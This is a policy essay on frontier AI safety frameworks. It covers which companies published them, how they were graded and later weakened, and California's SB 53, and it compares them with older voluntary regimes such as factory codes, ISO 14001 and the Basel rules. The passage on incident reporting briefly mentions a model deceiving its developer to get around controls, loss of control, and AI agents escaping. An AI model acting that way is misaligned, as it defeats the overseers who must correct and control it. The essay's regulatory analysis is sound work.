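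The table follows METR's list from December 2025. Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework. The index doesn't cover the other four companies in the last column, so METR's list is the latest source for them.

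Demand at home cannot alone explain who published, because one of the two Emirati signatories published and the other did not, and the same was true of the two Korean ones. Mistral is even harder to explain this way, because it comes from the region with the strictest AI law. It has signed the EU's code of practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers of the riskiest models can use that code to show compliance by giving a framework to the EU's AI Office. If Mistral has done this, European demand has produced a framework that only officials can read.

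The three Chinese companies face plenty of domestic demands, but for things other than safety frameworks. Rules from 2023 require them to remove unlawful AI-generated content, correct their models and report the matter to the authorities. Z.ai's chief executive has also signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it. Z.ai was willing to endorse a far more drastic measure than the Seoul commitments while leaving its own Seoul promise unfulfilled, perhaps because signing a statement takes much less work than writing a framework.

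Company size explains even less. IBM and Samsung, among the largest signatories, published only something narrower than a full policy, while Magic, a small start-up that makes AI coding tools, published a full one. Magic was one of the four late signatories that MLex (2025) reported in February 2025. By March, the two American companies among them had a framework and the two Chinese companies did not.

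The five companies that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have all published safety frameworks. Below that group, distance from the frontier no longer explains which companies published. Naver, G42 and Cohere published frameworks without having trained a frontier model, while Zhipu, whose models trail the best closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, did not.

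Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. Imitation may account for much of the difference, because American companies were close to the firms that invented these policies and hire from the same pool of researchers. Twenty companies are too few to separate imitation from other explanations. But local demand for safety frameworks is a poor explanation, because the American companies kept theirs after the federal government had stopped asking for them.

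### What companies did about their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most careful study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises, examines an older pledge that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The pledge had eight parts, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated images and sound. The study divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text. A company received a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

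The mean score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had the least time to act because it signed only in July 2024. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

The gap between early and later signatories has more to do with the type of company than with sincerity. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group. Foreign ownership does not seem to matter much either, since Canada's Cohere (43.4%) and Britain's Stability AI (36.7%) scored about the same as the other late signatories.

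The companies' scores varied just as widely from one promise to another. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the mean was about 17%. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but its individual scores fit the lower one. Labelling had the highest mean, 92.2%, partly because companies that don't generate images or sound passed automatically. The mean was 83.9% among the eight that do.

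These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well may score poorly because it has good reasons not to explain how. Generous marking can also raise a score. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a company had changed anything because of the pledge, so they recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done. The study scored companies only once, at the end of 2024, so it can't show whether their conduct lasted.

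The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies about every six months, so its index gives some idea of whether they are improving. Of the eight companies it graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta improved, four got worse (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) and three stayed the same. The declines may partly come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The index also covers far more than voluntary commitments, and its grades are the averaged opinions of seven experts.

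The institute's more specific findings are therefore more useful than its grades. More than a year after the Paris deadline, the institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. It based Anthropic's status on the company's own survey answers. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed, though several set their thresholds in terms of uplift. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely for some time. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already found a persistent gap between what companies publish and what they do.

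### How much the published frameworks promise

A company can follow its framework faithfully and still do very little if the framework requires little. Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the risk-management group SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework scores 0% if it doesn't address the subject, 50% if it addresses it moderately well and 100% if nothing could be better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria have different weights within four areas, and each area counts for a quarter of the total.

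| Area | What the graders looked for | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Known dangers, a search for new ones, and models of how harm could occur | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | Limits on acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Security, barriers to misuse, and continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
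| Governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings freely, and none described a real process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already thought of.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the weakness comes from what companies chose to include. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks and power stations without any new science.

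The three frameworks from outside the United States averaged 14%, compared with 21% for the American ones, but they weren't weaker on everything. G42 was the only company with a formal management committee for risk. Naver gives its board the final decision and tests its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Stelling and colleagues suggest such cases might mean that leading developers have something to learn from smaller ones, or that companies with less capable models find it easy to promise things they will rarely have to do. G42's score needs some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

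Stelling and colleagues graded promises on the assumption that companies would keep them. xAI's framework commits it to sharing test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the document that would normally contain them. A draft of the framework had also set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. A company can therefore score well and still behave poorly, and one with a thin document may be more careful than its score suggests.

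### Why there is so little evidence of effect

Frontier frameworks are meant to prevent disasters that are rare even without them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that a good framework lowers this to 1%. The chance of three catastrophe-free years is then about 74% without frameworks and 86% with them. Three such years are therefore likely either way, and it would take decades to see the difference in the record.

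There is also no good comparison group. The companies with the most detailed frameworks tend to have the most capable models and the largest safety teams, so their models may be both more dangerous and better protected for reasons unrelated to a published policy. Developers also run most of the tests themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra's refusals. Even Stelling and colleagues have to assume that a better framework means less risk.

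Researchers can look for decisions that a framework changed, such as a delayed release or a safeguard that a developer repaired after a failed test. OpenAI's pause on Astra is the best public example so far, although there are doubts about its cause. Anthropic's current policy may produce more such evidence because it requires regular risk reports and sets out how the company will choose outside reviewers and what access they will have. A reviewer who saw the drafts and the final decision could judge whether the policy had changed the decision, but the company picks the reviewer and can redact the published report.

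### How companies rewrote their promises

All the leading developers have revised their frameworks, and the new versions are often longer and cover more risks. But the changes below weaken individual provisions. Stelling and colleagues identified most of these changes by comparing successive versions.

| Framework | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A standing programme to find new kinds of risk | No such programme |
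| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts would test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts fuller versions of what it publishes |
| xAI, August 2025 | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" notify them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A threshold for "substantially" faster research, with no number |
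| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Nothing about competitors' risks | It may consider how much risk a model adds to that of competitors' models |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | No promise to pause alone |

Some of these changes may be improvements. Google DeepMind's revision removed the figure "twice the 2020–2024 rate", which may have been impossible to measure, and widened the range of risks the company covers. Meta promises in its 2026 framework to publish a description of how each advanced model should behave, including whether it allows itself to be shut down. But the Future of Life Institute counts Meta among four companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

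When a company explains a revision, it is easier to tell whether it has learned something or only given itself more freedom. Anthropic logs its revisions publicly and argued at length for version 3.0, and Stelling and colleagues cite the company as proof that this can be done. In a later update, version 3.1, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company is free to do that, and the statement shows how far the policy has moved from the 2025 version, which Anthropic described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate protection. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. This is a fair defence of the revision, but it also implies that the original promise might have failed as soon as it became expensive.

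If a company removes a threshold just after its model has crossed it, as xAI did, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious, whatever the explanation.

Clauses that tie a developer's requirements to its competitors' actions may do the most damage over time. If every developer may release a model that adds up to 5% to the risk from models already on the market, 15 successive releases can more than double the risk without anyone breaking a rule. Williams and Freund worried about the example Anthropic's revision would set, but Anthropic was following a trend among the leading developers as much as starting one. Google DeepMind had introduced its clause about competitors five months earlier, and OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

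After the revisions, a company abroad that copied one of these frameworks can either keep the older, stricter text and perhaps lose customers to the company that wrote it, or weaken its own version as well. The Seoul commitments don't prevent it from weakening its version, provided it explains the change publicly.

### When a promise becomes law

California's SB 53 makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory for large frontier developers, who must publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text METR quotes, the framework must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and judge whether a model has reached them. Stelling and colleagues write that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

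The law also requires all frontier developers, not only large ones, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for ordinary reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the incidents that count are theft of or tampering with model weights that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A developer might therefore not have to report an escape by AI agents that hurts nobody. The duty still goes beyond some voluntary policies. OpenAI told the institute in a survey that its policy contained no written requirement to notify any outside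 body.

Under SB 53, each company chooses its own thresholds for how dangerous a model may be, and the state can punish it for ignoring them. This gives cautious legal departments a reason to word commitments with "may" rather than "will". The fine is also small, since a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion earns $1 million in about 53 minutes. A penalty would therefore hurt mainly through bad publicity and any lawsuits that followed.

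*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that European enforcement has a similar weakness, because developers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Even without the taxonomy, the prospect of enforcement seems to have influenced developers. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained how its work matched the EU's code in July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

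Like OpenAI, Anthropic now keeps a separate document for these laws, a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues considered Anthropic's voluntary policy more comprehensive than this framework. Keeping the two separate may let a company revise its voluntary policy freely and risk a fine only over the legal document. Whether California would accept that distinction is untested.

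Companies intended to follow the White House commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force, so their replacement by law would have been a success. Frontier frameworks can be judged the same way, provision by provision. Developers still publish them, and the largest are now required to. Following the published text, once a promise, is now a legal duty. Developers can still choose their thresholds as freely as they could in 2023. Only the promise to pause has mostly ended, and SB 53 did not replace it.

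California law now requires large developers to keep publishing their safety frameworks even if they lose interest in them, whatever customers and governments elsewhere want. Officials in Nairobi or Jakarta can read the published frameworks, but the law gives them no right to see the incident reports.

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework, which probably excludes Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Canada, where Cohere is based, has no federal AI law to stop the company from taking its framework down.

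## What older voluntary regimes show

The first frontier safety framework dates only from 2023, so nobody can yet say whether Cohere or Naver will keep its framework for ten years. Other voluntary regimes are much older, and some have tens of thousands of participants in countries with very different governments. They offer a better test of the argument that a framework from abroad outlasts outside promotion only if benefits at home or from foreign customers cover its running costs.

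### Hewlett-Packard's factories

Many Western brands have a code of conduct for the factories that supply them, covering areas such as overtime, child labour and fire safety. Local law often requires much of this already, but officials may not enforce it. The brand sends auditors to the factory and can, in principle, take its orders elsewhere if the results are bad.

Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues (2015), in *Production goes global, compliance stays local*, analysed 484 audit reports on 261 factories supplying the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). The factories were in 14 countries, and the latest report was from January 2009. The auditors, mostly HP's own staff, usually spent two days on a first visit and checked the factory against a 53-item code. The researchers visited 45 factories themselves and found only a few practices that contradicted the reports.

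They then compared the 137 factories that HP had audited at least twice. The percentages below are the average share of items that a factory fully met at its latest audit.

| Location of factories | Labour | Health and safety | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (77 factories) | 54% | 44% | 69% |
| Other developing countries (34) | 84% | 73% | 85% |
| High-income countries (26) | 94% | 71% | 82% |

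Chinese factories also improved less between the first and latest audits, gaining six percentage points on labour standards, compared with 16 in the other developing countries, which included Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia.

The gap in labour standards between China and the other developing countries could have come from the factories themselves or from how HP treated them. The researchers therefore adjusted for how often HP had audited each factory, whether its managers had taken a 40-day training programme, how valuable its products were, whether it was one of HP's 100 largest suppliers, and whether it published a social responsibility report. The gap shrank only from 30 points to 26, and none of these factors clearly predicted compliance.

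Judging by World Bank ratings, regulators in China were about as effective as those in the other developing countries, but people had much less freedom to speak out and form associations. The researchers' fieldwork suggests why that mattered. In the mid-2000s, electronics factories in Guadalajara, Mexico, screened women for pregnancy before hiring them and kept workers on repeated short contracts to limit their benefits. HP pressed its suppliers to stop. Employers then began working with a local labour-rights group, CEREAL, which brought them workers' complaints. CEREAL handled more than 4,000 claims, typically in one to three months, while the courts took one to three years. By 2009, HP's auditors found no Mexican supplier breaking the code's rules on agency workers.

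HP also put pressure on its Chinese suppliers, but groups like CEREAL had little room to operate there. In a small-scale case of isomorphic mimicry, one factory in Shenzhen responded to a critical audit in 2007 by opening a branch of the official trade union, run by one of the factory's own human resources managers. A year later, only three of the 16 workers whom HP's auditors interviewed knew that the union existed, and the factory was underpaying overtime. Managers also told the researchers that local labour bureaus had promised not to enforce the limit on working hours until a factory reached nearly three times the legal maximum.

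The comparison has weaknesses. China was poorer than the average of the other developing countries at the time, and something else about it might explain the gap. HP had no unaudited factories for comparison, so the audits don't prove that its programme caused the improvements. The code also required factories to respect freedom of association "in accordance with local laws", which a Chinese factory could do while independent unions remained illegal, so the same words covered different conduct, as with red-teaming in Chinese AI standards.

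Even so, the study is good evidence that conduct depends on local conditions while the foreign promoter is still active. HP never stopped auditing, so the study can't show what happens after the promoter leaves. The study also shows that people need a safe way to make demands. Workers in Shenzhen presumably wanted their overtime pay as much as workers in Guadalajara wanted their benefits, but *d* in the earlier model includes only the people who ask.

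### Audits of 21,836 factories

*Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014), a much larger study, found effects from both ends of the supply chain. It used 44,383 audits of 21,836 factories in 47 countries, all conducted by one auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. American buyers requested 81% of the audits, and nearly two-thirds took place in China. The researchers counted violations of rules that apply similarly everywhere, such as those on child labour, forced labour, working hours and the minimum wage. They left out the right to organise because auditors apply it differently from country to country.

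An average audit found 6.4 violations. The table gives the estimated change when a condition rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. The standard deviation measures how widely the audits differed.

| Condition | Change in violations per audit |
|---|---|
| Press freedom in the factory's country | 1.71 fewer |
| Social and environmental concern in the buyer's country | 0.99 fewer |
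| Protection of workers' collective rights in local law | 0.41 fewer |
| International labour treaties the factory's country has ratified | 0.28 fewer (weak evidence) |
| International non-governmental organisations per million people | No clear effect |

Toffel and colleagues suspect that press freedom matters because journalists and local activists can expose factories that break the rules. They can't confirm this with their data, and countries with a free press differ from those without one in many other ways.

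The result for buyers is somewhat uncertain. It comes from a survey with questions mostly about the environment, and nearly all the audits were for buyers in three countries. Germany had the lowest score of any buyer country and Canada had a high one, so the result depends heavily on differences between a few groups of buyers. Buyers from low-scoring countries also tended to use a different kind of audit, and this may still affect the result even though the researchers adjusted for it.

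National conditions also leave most of the variation in violations unexplained. The variance among factories within a country was about twelve times the variance between countries, so a government or buyer that judged a factory by its country would often be wrong.

Toffel and colleagues' findings suggest that pressure from customers abroad also helps sustain a framework. This contradicts the original claim that only local benefits can do so, and supports the corrected version, which counts both. They also found that auditors reported about two more violations when the buyer paid for the audit than when the factory did, which is relevant to AI companies that choose and pay their own evaluators.

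*Glocal Impact*, from the D'Amore-McKim School of Business, summarises another study of suppliers, which found that audits improved conditions most in countries with strong legal systems, and that cooperation between buyer and supplier worked best where civil society was strong. So a foreign buyer can raise standards, but it has to adapt its methods to the host country's institutions.

### Certified and uncertified factories

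In China and Indonesia, the sociologist Tim Bartley compared factories that follow a code with factories that don't, which neither of these large studies does. His book *Rules without Rights* (2018) examines labour standards and sustainable forestry in authoritarian China and democratic Indonesia.

Certification made very little difference to workers. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review*, Bartley found that certified Chinese garment factories were no better than uncertified ones on wages, prompt payment, verbal abuse or workers' knowledge of labour law, after adjusting for worker and factory type. In Indonesia, 30% of workers in both certified and uncertified factories had non-permanent jobs, although Indonesian law expressly prohibited this. Serious grievances against management were equally common in both groups.

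Certification can have no effect even if a factory's location matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories in one country average ten violations and those in another average five, whether or not they are certified. Comparing factories across the two countries, as Distelhorst and colleagues did with real ones, would show a large effect of location, while comparing certified and uncertified factories within either country, as Bartley did, would show no effect of certification.

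Indonesian workers have had far more freedom to organise than Chinese workers, yet certified factories in Indonesia still broke the law as often as others. This suggests that an open society isn't enough to make a foreign standard work. Maechler (2020), in *Regulating Globalisation*, summarises Bartley's explanation as a failure to take account of the places where the rules operate. Foreign customers had given factories a reason to obtain certificates, but apparently not a strong enough reason to change how they treated workers. Bartley's evidence weakens the idea that customers abroad can replace local demand, at least where they reward a certificate without checking what the factory does.

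### ISO 14001 and foreign buyers

The environmental standard ISO 14001 is a better example of foreign demand. ISO, a non-governmental body that writes international standards, introduced it in 1996. To be certified, a company writes an environmental policy, sets measurable targets, puts a senior manager in charge and trains its staff. It then pays an outside auditor to check the system every year. The company chooses its own targets, much as an AI developer chooses its thresholds, but the company must also obey local environmental law.

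Certification can cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per site, but companies had certified more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries by the end of 2009.

Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, who also developed the theory of voluntary clubs, studied how trade and foreign investment affect the adoption of ISO 14001. *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encourages companies to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets have adopted it. *Investing Up* (2007) found a similar pattern for foreign investment in 98 countries from 1996 to 2002. Adoption was higher in countries whose investors came from places where ISO 14001 was already common, but the total amount of investment didn't matter.

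Berliner and Prakash argue in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013) that foreign interest matters most where the local government is weak. They reason that where companies can bribe inspectors, foreign customers may assume a clean factory is as dirty as its neighbours, because they can't easily see how it operates. A certificate lets the factory stand out. A factory in a country with reliable inspectors has less need of a certificate for this purpose, because customers already trust the law.

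To test this, Berliner and Prakash collected data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. For each country, they averaged the number of certificates in its export markets, giving more weight to the markets that bought more. For example, a country that sent 60% of its exports to a market with 10,000 certificates and 40% to one with 500 would score 6,200. They calculated a similar score using the number of certificates in foreign investors' home countries, and used corruption ratings to represent weak environmental enforcement.

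In a country about as corrupt as Nigeria or Paraguay, and average in other respects, a high export score was associated with about 3.3 more certified sites than a low one, and a high investment score with 1.7 more. These are small numbers, but the median country had only 18 certified sites. The effect of exports disappeared in countries that controlled corruption at least as well as Slovenia or Uruguay, and the effect of investment disappeared at around the level of Brazil or Turkey.

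Corrupt countries still had fewer certificates overall, so foreign customers only partly made up for weak government. Later work supports the basic finding. *Public Authority and Private Rules* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) studied 10,000 firms in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and found that exporters and foreign-owned firms were more likely to seek certification where regulators were weak. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2019) combined 20 years of published studies and found that exporting still had a real effect after correcting for journals' bias towards positive results.

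### Certificates and pollution

A certificate shows that an auditor approved a management system, and anecdotal evidence suggests that auditors rarely fail the companies that pay them. Researchers therefore have to look at pollution as well as certificates to find out whether demand from foreign buyers replaced local demand.

In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), Potoski and Prakash compared certification with pollution in up to 159 countries between 1991 and 2005. In countries with lax environmental rules, more certificates were associated with lower emissions of sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant. Countries with strict rules showed no such effect, perhaps because companies there already had to do most of what the standard required. The standard had no detectable effect on water pollution anywhere. Potoski and Prakash think companies concentrate on air pollution because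 people notice it more.

The benefit to air quality was modest. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that a 1% increase in adoption is associated with a fall of about 0.064% in sulphur dioxide. At that rate, doubling the number of certificates would mean roughly 4% less sulphur dioxide.

So foreign buyers partly replaced local demand for certificates, and this came with somewhat cleaner air. It had no measurable benefit for people who live beside a polluted river and whose own government won't protect them. This is strong evidence against the claim that a framework needs local support to spread, and it fits the expectation that foreign customers pay only for what matters to them. But these studies cover years when foreign interest in ISO 14001 was growing, so they can't show whether factories would keep their systems if that interest faded.

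Berliner and Prakash also worry that, in the longer term, a government may feel less pressure to build its own inspectorate if certificates satisfy the exporters' customers. A government that accepted a developer's foreign test results in place of its own checks could likewise neglect to build an inspectorate.

### The Basel bank capital rules

Regulators, like companies, adopt foreign standards, and the longest record of their doing so is in bank regulation. A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors do. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors mostly from large economies, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary business loan of $100 required $8 of capital. The committee's rules have no legal force until a country adopts them.

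Later versions, Basel II and Basel III, are much more complicated. Basel II, for example, lets some large banks calculate their risks with their own statistical models, which supervisors have to check. A poorer country may have few people able to check such models, and its banks may mostly take deposits and make simple loans. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), edited by Emily Jones, asks why such countries adopt these rules anyway. Its case studies cover ten countries, including Pakistan, Rwanda, Angola and Ethiopia, and a monetary union in West Africa, none of which has a seat on the committee.

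Reputation abroad is a large part of why countries adopt the Basel banking rules. Politicians may want to attract investors or turn their capital city into a financial centre, as Rwanda's government did. Banks that expand into other countries need to reassure the supervisors there. Regulators also meet foreign colleagues who treat the latest Basel rules as a sign of competence, and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank may encourage them to adopt those rules. Ethiopia kept foreign banks out and steered lending towards its own development plans, so it had less reason to care about its reputation abroad and held back from the newer rules.

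These cases weaken the earlier argument that foreign markets do little to support a regulator's framework, because a regulator may want foreign investors and supervisors to trust its country's banks.

The same motive can lead a government to adopt a standard to impress outsiders but not enforce it, because enforcement would hurt powerful people at home. The volume calls this "mock compliance", and its chapter on Angola gives an example. Angolan banks depended on foreign banks for international payments, so the country needed to look well regulated. But some of the Angolan banks had politically connected owners, who had little to gain from strict supervision.

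A country's concern for its reputation abroad can keep rules formally in force for years, but enforcement depends on whether politicians, banks and regulators at home want it. The Basel cases give much stronger evidence that local demand affects conduct than that it affects adoption. An AI regulator that copied the EU's code to attract investment could end up in Angola's position, with rules that reassure foreign investors but that local officials never apply.

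### American nuclear security aid in Russia

Factory codes, ISO 14001 and the Basel rules all kept their foreign supporters, so the evidence on what happens when outside help ends comes from American nuclear aid to Russia. That aid, however, was a programme between governments and had no commercial customers.

From 1991 the United States paid to dismantle Soviet weapons, and it later helped Russia protect the uranium and plutonium that thieves could use to make a bomb. American specialists helped sites install fences, cameras and radiation detectors, keep better records and train their staff. Russia declined to renew the main agreement, which expired in June 2013. At the end of 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine, Russia stopped most of the remaining joint work on security at its nuclear sites.

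The dismantled weapons stayed dismantled, since nobody had to pay each year to keep them that way. Security at the sites is much harder to assess. For its 2020 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, interviewed officials and specialists who believed that American help had considerably improved security. Russia had since strengthened some of its regulations and was still spending money on its sites, but probably not enough to replace the American contribution. Some specialists worried about theft by insiders. The United States knew little else about the sites because its staff could no longer visit them.

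This case supports the premises that outside support is temporary and that good conduct has recurring costs, since fences and detectors need maintenance and guards must be paid every month. It also fits the idea from the model that outside money does the most lasting good when it buys something that is expensive to create but cheap to maintain.

The Russian case doesn't prove that a framework lapses without local demand. The Russian government had its own reasons to keep bomb material away from thieves and terrorists, which may be why some of the work continued. Outside support lasted more than twenty years, and Russia did at least as much as the United States to end it. When the American specialists left, outsiders also lost their best way of finding out whether Russian staff still followed the procedures. A foreign programme that helps a small country test AI models could create the same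 problem if only its own staff check the results.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A factory or bank operates in the host country, where inspectors can visit, workers can complain to a local court, and the central bank can revoke a bank's licence. A frontier model is usually built and controlled elsewhere, so local people and institutions have no such power over the most important decisions. The older evidence therefore applies best to deployment-level measures. If a hospital in Nairobi uses an American model, local staff, patients, journalists and regulators could notice a failure and complain, much as the workers in Guadalajara did, but they can't see whether the developer has secured its model weights.

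The direction of trade is also different. HP was the customer, and its suppliers followed its code to keep its orders. With AI, the host country is usually the customer, but its government would probably have less leverage than HP did. HP had about 1,000 production suppliers, while a government that wants a frontier model can choose from only a handful of developers. Even HP kept buying from factories that broke its code, and a government with fewer alternatives would find it harder to stop buying.

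The companies most like HP's suppliers are Naver, G42 and Cohere, which adopted a foreign type of policy and operate partly in their own countries. Evidence from exporters may be somewhat relevant to them, since a foreign customer could ask for their test results. It is much less relevant to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose frameworks began at home. In Russia the host government blocked foreign inspectors, while in Britain's dispute over access to new models the developers' home government blocked access.

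Factory auditors also have an easier job than AI evaluators. They can see a blocked fire exit and count hours on a timesheet, yet they still find different numbers of violations depending on who pays them. AI evaluators have to judge what a model might do in situations they haven't tested. The policies they check also change faster. ISO has revised its environmental standard only a few times since 1996, whereas Anthropic's policy went from its first version to version 3.4 in less than three years. A host regulator might take that long to hire and train its first testers.

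Finally, there are too few frontier developers for the statistical comparisons that make the older studies persuasive. Toffel and colleagues could compare more than 20,000 factories, so a few unusual ones made little difference to the result. METR found only twelve published frontier frameworks. A leading developer's revision can also influence all the other developers, whereas one garment factory dropping its code may have little effect on its neighbours.
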